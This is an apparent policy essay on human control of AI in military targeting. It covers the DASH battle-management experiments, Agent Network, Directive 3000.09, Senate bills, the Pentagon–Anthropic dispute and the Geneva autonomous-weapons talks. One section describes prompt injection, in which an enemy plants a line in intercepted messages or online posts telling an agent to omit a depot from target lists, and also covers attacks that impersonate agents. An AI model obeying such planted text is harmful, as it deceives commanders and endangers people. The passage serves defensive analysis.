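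The result depends on leaving out the control that leaders lose when they automate. If a government values that control at more than 1 on this scale, it does better to keep the checks whatever its rival does. China's leaders have strong reasons to value it that highly. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (2025) describes how Xi has centralised decision-making in his own hands, although doctrine tells commanders to delegate. A party that distrusts its generals has little reason to let a program start a war. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that scientists at China's National Defence University built an "AI commander" but confined it to laboratory simulations, because China forbids AI to lead its forces. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting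 algorithms decide who lives and dies. American commanders also insist that people make the final decision to fire.

This reply is more convincing about starting a war than about fighting one, because Xi could keep sole authority to order an attack and still let software choose thousands of targets afterwards. Distrust of his officers might even make that attractive to him. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020) expected AI to decentralise the lower levels of war and speed up decisions there, while leaving the nuclear balance between the great powers intact. They wrote before either side had software agents that could draft plans.

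The human check is also a small part of the delay. In the carrier example, faster data handling cut the time from 35 minutes to 17. Giving an officer two minutes to examine the image would raise it to 19 minutes and enlarge the search area from about 780 to 970 km², still less than a third of the original 3,300 km². Updating the missile in flight would remove most of that disadvantage. The pressure to skip the check is much stronger in missile defence, as with Patriot.

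Central approval requires a working link to the centre. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack the PLA's networks early in a war, to confuse its commanders and set them against their commissars. If the attacks succeeded, Chinese missile units might be unable to get permission to fire. Beijing would have to accept that risk or delegate the decision beforehand, either to officers it doesn't trust or to software its own experts doubt.

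## Software agents that propose attacks: the DASH experiments and Agent Network

The American military is also developing software that drafts plans of attack. This is harder than labelling a vehicle in an image or, as FIRESTORM did, choosing a weapon to fire at it, because a plan must specify which forces do what, when and against which target. If a bomber can approach by three routes, each route may need different tankers, jammers and escorts. The US Air Force tested such software in 2025, and in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents that would offer options to commanders in several theatres.

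### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Programmers came to Las Vegas for about two weeks at a time to work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each round focused on one part of the battle managers' job.

The first round took place in April 2025. Participants had to work out which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying something on the map, were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid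 solutions and made errors about as often as people did. Everyone used the software second, so practice probably explains some of the improvement, though hardly a sevenfold one. Giving half of the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

In the second round, that summer, the software had to recommend the best available weapon against an already identified target, a version of the assignment problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single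 problem.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. The software therefore produced only about three times as many plans, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans per unit of time and gets a 400-fold difference. The official "30 times" must be based on something else. A commander needs one good plan, so on Claude's figures the software can save at most 16 minutes, minus the time people take to check its work.

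Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its seeker might not detect the target. He told reporters that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future", and that two weeks had not been long enough to build in proper checks. According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people. That can be consistent with Claude's description, since people also write bad plans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

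If 70% of the plans are sound, an officer who receives ten will get three bad ones on average. This does little harm if the officer can spot them. Someone who knows the weather can reject an unsuitable infrared weapon in seconds, provided the screen shows the seeker type. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wanted to keep the first uses narrow so that operators would still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

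### 97% against 48%

The third round, in September 2025, produced the best-known result. Six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

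Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, explained much of this gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators beyond their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand and forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. A staff planning with weapons it uses every day would very probably score above 48%. But staffs also face unfamiliar problems in war, and the best tools' ability to recall all the guidance is a real advantage there.

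Before the test, the winning company had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. At a theatre headquarters, somebody would have to keep doing this as reports arrived from dozens of sources. Cropsey called incompatible data formats one of his toughest problems.

The comparison is also between the best tool and the average human performance. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would come first by luck. Suppose seven tools each write 30 plans, and each plan has a 70% chance of being valid. The best of the seven would score about 81% on average. Luck of this size can't explain the best tool's 97%, so that tool was probably very good at these problems. The published results do not include the other tools' scores or the best human crew's, so they can't show how a typical tool would compare with a strong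 staff.

Weather is a more serious gap because it caused the error that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The third round therefore provides little evidence about whether the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud. Ohlund reported that nobody observed hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Plans can fail for other reasons, though, and 3% of the best tool's plans did.

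First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her trust in the software grew during the experiment. A first draft that is 80% right saves time as long as the person finishing it can find the other 20%. People who trust the software more are less likely to look for that 20%, which is how automation bias begins.

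According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for real staffs to use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, each correctly 97% of the time and independently of the others, the whole plan would be right about 67% of the time.

### Beyond the script

Scripted trials make it fairly easy to compare people and software because everyone gets the same problem, but the organisers have to settle many things that would be uncertain in a war. The participants in DASH used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and in the second round their targets had already been identified. A trial of this kind measures whether a plan suits its target, not whether the target has been identified correctly. A tool given the Minab school's old label could have written a valid plan for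 striking it as a naval building.

A plan that looks valid may also fail because the enemy moves its radars after the first attack, or has learned which approach the software usually proposes. Testing for this would require a second team that can see some of the plans and change its own forces in response.

The latest round came slightly closer to that. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew, led by a Space Force officer, that faced changes in the rules of engagement mid-scenario. This is a good test because such a change can forbid a plan that was permissible a minute earlier. The Air Force also owned the software that connected the competing applications, so it could swap one company's tool for another's. The official account gives no accuracy figures.

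Ohlund wants future rounds to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more realistic but harder to score. If three experienced officers would choose three different plans, a figure like 97% depends heavily on who marks the plans.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop. The model breaks a request into steps, queries a database or runs another program, reads the result and chooses the next step. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, describes how a coordinating agent can divide a task among several specialised agents. One might check radar tracks, another the weather and a third the available aircraft.

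The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System (MSS), and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

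Perez, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will include "predictive targeting". The phrase could mean predicting where a rocket launcher will drive next, which extends tracking. It could also mean predicting which people or buildings will become threats, which would be much closer to what Lavender did in Gaza. These two kinds of prediction would need very different evidence and safeguards.

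In the war with Iran, commanders could ask for a list of a certain kind of target and receive it within minutes. Agent Network scans continuously and can raise matters that no one has asked about. This is useful when a launcher appears at three in the morning, but it also means that the agents' settings influence what a headquarters spends its time on.

### The options a commander never sees

According to the Pentagon, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is a clear and important limit if "select" means giving the final approval. But an agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has already discarded almost everything else, leaving the commander to choose among those three.

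Suppose that a rocket launcher is parked in a village and the software has found four ways to deal with it:

| Option | Minutes until impact | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets now | 3 | 80% | 4 |
| Aircraft now | 5 | 85% | 3 |
| Armed drone now | 6 | 60% | 1 |
| Follow it out of the village, then fire | 12 | 55% | 0 |

If the screen shows only the three options most likely to succeed, it leaves out the last one. A careful commander may then pick the drone, believing that the launcher can't be destroyed with fewer than one expected civilian death. Ranking by civilian deaths would put the missing option first, and its chance of success is only five percentage points lower than the drone's. Under either ranking a person makes the decision, but whoever wrote the ranking rule has decided which trade-offs that person can consider. The rule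 also affects the duty of precaution, because a commander who never sees the less harmful method can hardly choose it.

Human staffs also filter options. Generals don't read 300 plans for one target, and a tired staff may offer three versions of the same idea. Software can search far more possibilities, and Ohlund values it partly because it keeps several paths open as a battle develops. Filtering by software differs from filtering by staff mostly in its scale and in the general's chance to ask questions. A biased ranking rule could be in use in three theatres at once, while a biased staff officer affects one headquarters. The general can also ask the officer what else the staff considered, and usually gets an honest answer from someone who was there.

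Agents gain more influence if they also decide which targets come first. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes using them to set priorities on the joint target list according to conditions in the battle, such as the enemy's capabilities and likely approaches. It also proposes using agents to predict shortages of fuel and munitions, and to ensure that plans account for the enemy's point of view. The last two uses seem safer, since a wrong warning about fuel may lead only to an unnecessary phone call, while a target that moves from 400th place to fourth may be hit by a missile the same day.

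Some remedies are simple. The screen could always include the options to wait, look again or do nothing, and could show which factor decided the ranking. A second group of planners could work through a small random sample of cases without the software. If they often preferred a plan the agents had discarded, the commander would know the filter needed changing.

### Right once and right every time

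Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two outside views of agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models can do only a limited amount of computation per unit of text they produce, so there must be tasks they can't do correctly. The limit is real, but an agent can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program, such as an assignment solver, which is just as accurate when an agent starts it. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

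Language models' inconsistency is better documented than any absolute limit on what they can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

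The study used everyday questions that each needed only one reply, so it did not test the models on military tasks or as agents. Kelly and colleagues also based the questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary work should be lower. Still, the study shows that a high score on one attempt can hide a good deal of inconsistency, including in reading images.

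Agents that scan continuously give even a small error rate many chances to matter. Suppose that an agent checks 1,000 buildings every hour for signs of military use and is right 97% of the time:

1,000 × 24 × 0.03 = 720 wrong answers a day

If every mistake is independent, each building has about a 52% chance of at least one wrong answer in a day. A system that alerts a commander after a single positive check would soon flag many harmless buildings. Running each check three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 720 wrong answers to about 64, but only if the mistakes are random. If a shadow makes a school bus look like a launcher, the agent may well report a launcher all three times.

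Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, uses results published by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, to show how uneven agents can be. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement as a hobby, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on particular missions and take responsibility for the risk themselves.

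Qualifying agents task by task is sensible and fits Cropsey's preference for narrow uses. But comparing agents to subordinates can mislead. A commander who has seen a captain plan a difficult operation can safely assume that the captain can read a clock. Nichols's example shows that a commander cannot make such assumptions about an agent, so its success at planning an air campaign is poor evidence that it has read the date on a satellite image correctly.

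### Planted instructions and lost doubts

An agent that reasons well can still propose a bad attack if its information is wrong. If it reads the official target database, it gets the same outdated labels a person would, but faster. Enemies can also plant false data, as Russian and Ukrainian forces do with dummy weapons.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that older software lacked. A model receives both its instructions and the material it analyses as text, and may treat some of that material as an instruction. For example, an enemy who expects an agent to read intercepted messages could write in one of them that a certain depot should be left off every list. A human analyst would find the sentence odd and report it, but a poorly protected agent might follow it and omit the depot without anyone noticing. MSS can reportedly take in social media posts, so an enemy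 might only need to post the instruction online.

Networks of agents can spread such errors. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attackers impersonated one agent to another or hid instructions in the material agents exchanged. In systems without adequate safeguards, the attacks had success rates of up to 100%. They also cite evidence that agents do worse as tasks get longer, because early mistakes affect all the later steps.

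Honest agents can also lose each other's doubts. Suppose that one agent is 70% sure that an object is a launcher and passes on the word "launcher". A second agent, taking that as fact, writes a plan with a 90% chance of destroying it. The real chance of destroying a launcher is

0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

and there is a 30% chance that the plan attacks something else. The commander sees only 90%. Software can avoid this by sending the confidence along with the label, but every agent in the chain has to use it.

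Braga and colleagues propose that agents obey only orders from identified sources in the chain of command, that each agent have access only to the data its task requires, and that nothing affect a weapon until a person has approved it. Every recommendation would come with the chain of evidence behind it. They would test a prototype in a simulated exercise. The measures would include how many recommendations had a complete chain of evidence, how often planted instructions worked, and how often officers overrode the agents. These are much better measures than options per second. The system is still only a design, and no one has tested it in a military headquarters.

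### Records for an investigation

After a bad strike, investigators need to know what the agents read and what they left out. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the Pentagon should refuse contracts for software whose reasoning is hard to audit and require a log of why the software preferred one course of action to another.

A language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer, so a useful log would supplement the agent's written explanation with facts that others can check: the model version, each source the agent opened and the date of the information, every option it generated, which ones it displayed, and who approved which. Investigators could then run the same agent on the same data a hundred times. If it proposed the strike 98 times, the fault probably lies in the data or the ranking rule. If it did so only four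 times, the commander acted on a fluke, and the headquarters should have required several runs to agree.

Logs help only if someone keeps track of the agents. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were enthusiastically deploying agents and letting people build their own. The official considered tracking each agent's performance a major challenge, and Defense One reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Agent Network could help, since Perez reports that it is meant to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build separate tools. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight, but its announcement contained no test results.

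### Autonomous Warfare Command

Agents that plan attacks will increasingly have cheap drones to assign, and the Pentagon wants a new command to supply those drones. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed a bill that would allow a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, with special authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reports that a four-star general would lead the command if the committee's version became law.

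Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to combine purchasing with operations so that troops and engineers can change equipment quickly, a lesson Hegseth drew from Ukraine. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Each service will also set up a command under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

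Critics doubt that one headquarters should run a whole class of tools. Common Dreams quotes Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, who expects many robotic systems to become part of a soldier's personal equipment and wants the lowest levels of each service to control them. Ukraine's experience supports this for short-range drones, whose crews choose most of their own targets. A central command could still help by buying drones in bulk and setting common data standards. Without those standards, planning agents could not determine which drones are ready or what they do when they lose contact.

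The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission concerns building and sustaining unmanned forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November requires the project's leaders to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027. They want an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

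Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in late October that the command's start-up funds depended on a budget bill that might not pass. In early December the command still needed authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress passed no law. That might be enough to begin buying and testing drones together, but a new unified combatant command requires legislation.

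## Rules on human control in Washington and Geneva

The Pentagon promises that commanders will make every decision about the attacks Agent Network proposes. That promise rests on policy, which the Pentagon can change. In 2026, the White House ordered a new version of the main policy directive, senators drafted a law, an AI company tried to keep limits in its contract, and most governments at a conference in Geneva wanted a treaty. These efforts mainly concerned weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, whereas the software in Gaza and Iran mostly recommended targets to people.

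### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), whose central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human "in the loop". The 2023 version also does neither.

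*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version of the policy makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. One minimum review time would not suit every target, because a missile-defence crew may have to let the software fire during a heavy attack, while staff choosing a building to bomb can take days. A minimum of ten minutes per target would stop the crew from firing in time, and a minimum of fifteen seconds would not improve the staff's work. But without a number or a test, the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, and outsiders rarely learn how it decided.

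The detailed requirements are stricter than the central phrase suggests. Developers have to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a rule might have prevented the F/A-18 accident, in which an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready status without realising that the software would then fire.

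How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on its category. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself after activation, even if an operator can override it. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a particular model do not. Applied to some familiar kinds of system, the definitions give these results:

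| System | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, protecting a base from missiles | Supervised autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets but controls no weapon | Not a weapon | The directive does not apply |

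Three of the Pentagon's highest officials must approve the weapon in a senior review before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt, although they still need ordinary testing. The automatic mode in which a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 would therefore probably be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

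Developers need a new review if they change a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating conditions so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could become a heavy burden for developers of cheap drones, whose recognition models may need retraining every month if an enemy changes its decoys that often. The directive requires weapons that developers can reprogram quickly, but it leaves officials to judge when a retrained model is substantially different. Officials are likely to face that judgement more often under the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, since Hegseth wants it to speed up such changes.

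### Software that only recommends

The Maven Smart System (MSS) does not fire weapons, so on a plain reading it falls outside the directive, which exempts systems that are not weapon systems. However, the boundary is unclear, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes alerting an operator to potential targets and prioritising selected ones. The directive applies to software that does this on board a drone, but probably not to a server at headquarters that does it and sends the approved order to a gun.

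A lawyer could argue that the server, the network and the gun together are one weapon system. The testing rules would then apply. But because a person approves each target, the combined system would be semi-autonomous and would still not need senior review.

The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020, which the directive repeats, apply to all of the department's AI, including software by itself. They require auditable methods, testing for a defined use, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the three senior officials do not have to confirm that a targeting platform meets these requirements before troops use it.

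The directive is designed to reduce "unintended engagements", which are mainly attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The mistake at Minab was different because planners had put the building on the target list, so a missile that worked perfectly would still have hit the school.

### The White House order and the bills in Congress

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text as the governing rule.

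The order calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This is closer to human supervision than to human approval, and the order doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The new directive must also respect the chain of command, but a supervised weapon could meet that requirement as well as one that needs approval.

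Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks that a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive would pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could use their judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a limited update of the directive's definitions.

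The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more emphasis on speed of adoption. Oliverio reports that it calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work and operational concepts around what AI can do now. The strategy is compatible with the directive, because software that saves an hour of retyping leaves more time for checking. But the redesign will affect much staff work that the directive doesn't cover. A headquarters that has reorganised to approve a thousand targets a day will find it hard to go back to fifty if the software proves unreliable.

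Senators want to put some of the policy into law. Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly sponsored a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

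The Senate draft turns these phrases into specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and revert to manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must record the data and logic it uses to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Such a collection could have helped after the 1991 Gulf War, when accounts of Patriot's near misses remained anecdotal.

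The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so the senators were not trying to slow the technology down in general.

For software that recommends targets, the record-keeping requirement would probably matter most. Liang describes the draft as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply more broadly than the directive. The draft also depends heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

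The House committee's much less detailed version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would let the department decide more of the specifics. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law. Congress had enacted neither version by early December.

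### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's July 2025 contract restricted the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had previously accepted these limits and now wanted them removed, but Anthropic refused to remove them.

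The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "Supply Chain Risk". This designation requires every company that sells to the Pentagon to remove Claude from the products it uses in its Pentagon work. For a supplier, this is much worse than losing one contract, because its other customers may have to choose between using its model and keeping their own military business. Liang calls the Pentagon's measures unprecedented.

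The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. A supplier that can restrict or switch off software during a war may also endanger the troops who rely on it. In June the White House addressed this concern with a policy that no supplier may have the power to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

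The June order also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as ending contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The order is slightly narrower because it covers only repeated conduct, so a company that asks for a limit during negotiations and then drops it may keep its contracts.

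The main argument for letting a supplier limit the use of its models in autonomous weapons is reliability. A developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and language models that perform very well on a single attempt can be much less consistent over repeated attempts. A customer in a hurry may use a model before testing for this. A limit on one use also leaves the military free to buy the model for other purposes.

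A contract allowing "any lawful use" offers less protection than it may appear to, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive its reviews without asking Congress. If Congress wrote its requirement for human judgement into law, such a contract would have to respect it. That would settle much of the argument about weapons, with the limit set by elected officials.

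According to CSIS, Anthropic challenged the designation in court and had mixed results by the spring. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The June order then extended the government's demands to the whole industry, so any supplier that wants to impose the same two limits as Anthropic now faces the same conflict.

A supplier has limited power to enforce its terms. It can refuse to sell, and it can cut off a service that runs on its own computers, as Microsoft did with some services for Israel's Unit 8200. But once a model runs on a classified government network, the company may be unable to see what people use it for, and a rival can replace the supplier.

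The terms in this dispute would also have allowed the uses of Claude that journalists reported in the war with Iran. People approved the strikes whether Claude suggested targets or only drew attention to points of interest, so Claude was not operating a fully autonomous weapon. Even if Anthropic had won the argument about autonomous weapons, MSS could have kept producing target lists in the same way.

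### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026 for a five-day review conference.

Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states were willing to finish within a year. According to the legal news service Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. They and their supporters argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts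 98 supporters, although Jurist describes these states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text from draft to draft. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but the successive wordings show how much the majority gave up:

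| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 am | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The final decision of 21 November gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

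Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross's disappointment is easier to justify, because supporters of such rules lost the commitment to a binding result and the explicit reference to prohibitions, and received two more years of talks in return. Thöni does have a point, because the experts could still produce a draft protocol.

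Even with the stronger wording, Russia or the United States could have joined the negotiations and blocked a treaty in 2028. Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did to ban cluster munitions. That ban limits what British forces may request from American forces, even though the United States never joined it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise influence joint operations without binding the countries that build most of the weapons.

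### Would a treaty cover recommendations?

The United Nations guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that loses its link and searches for its own target would fit this definition, as would a Patriot in automatic mode, unless negotiators exempted missile defence. Lavender, MSS and Agent Network would fall outside it because a person approves each attack, even if approval takes 20 seconds.

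A government could argue that such a brief approval is meaningless and that the software really selected the target. Other governments would then ask how long an approval must take to count, and each military would probably find its own practice acceptable.

Negotiators could instead write a rule for any software that proposes a person or object for attack. This would cover Lavender and MSS, but it might also cover an ordinary spreadsheet that sorts targets by priority. At a congressional hearing in September, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, because such systems can give very different answers after a small change in their input. That question could distinguish Lavender and MSS from a spreadsheet that sorts by a number someone typed in, which doesn't use statistical inference.

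Public opinion may not push governments towards the broader rule. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People distinguished less among the other uses, and those who saw AI as beneficial were more likely to support them. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it despite the risks. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, before the war with Iran, so the survey can't show whether the Minab strike changed people's views.

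### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia has an obvious interest in avoiding new limits, but its argument against them is strong. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to anyone who plans or approves an attack, whatever software they used. An officer who approves a man's death after listening to his voice for 20 seconds may already be breaking the law, and an officer who ignores existing law could ignore a treaty too. A treaty could also become outdated quickly, or prevent an army from replacing a weapon with one that would hit fewer civilians.

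Additional Protocol I also requires its members to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. A government could treat targeting software as a method of warfare and review it under that rule now.

The main weakness of this argument is that the existing duties are general. The duty of precaution requires militaries to do everything feasible, but each military decides how much checking that means and seldom explains its decision. The duty also doesn't specify what records officers must keep of the software's output, so investigators of a bad strike may be unable to find out what the officer saw, even when they know which law applied.

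The duty to suspend an attack when a target turns out to be civilian assumes that somebody can notice and intervene. If a drone that searches for targets on its own loses contact with its operators, only its software can do that. New limits on the area, time and types of target would be more useful for these drones than for a platform that an officer is monitoring, where better records might be enough.

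### Time, information, power to refuse and audit

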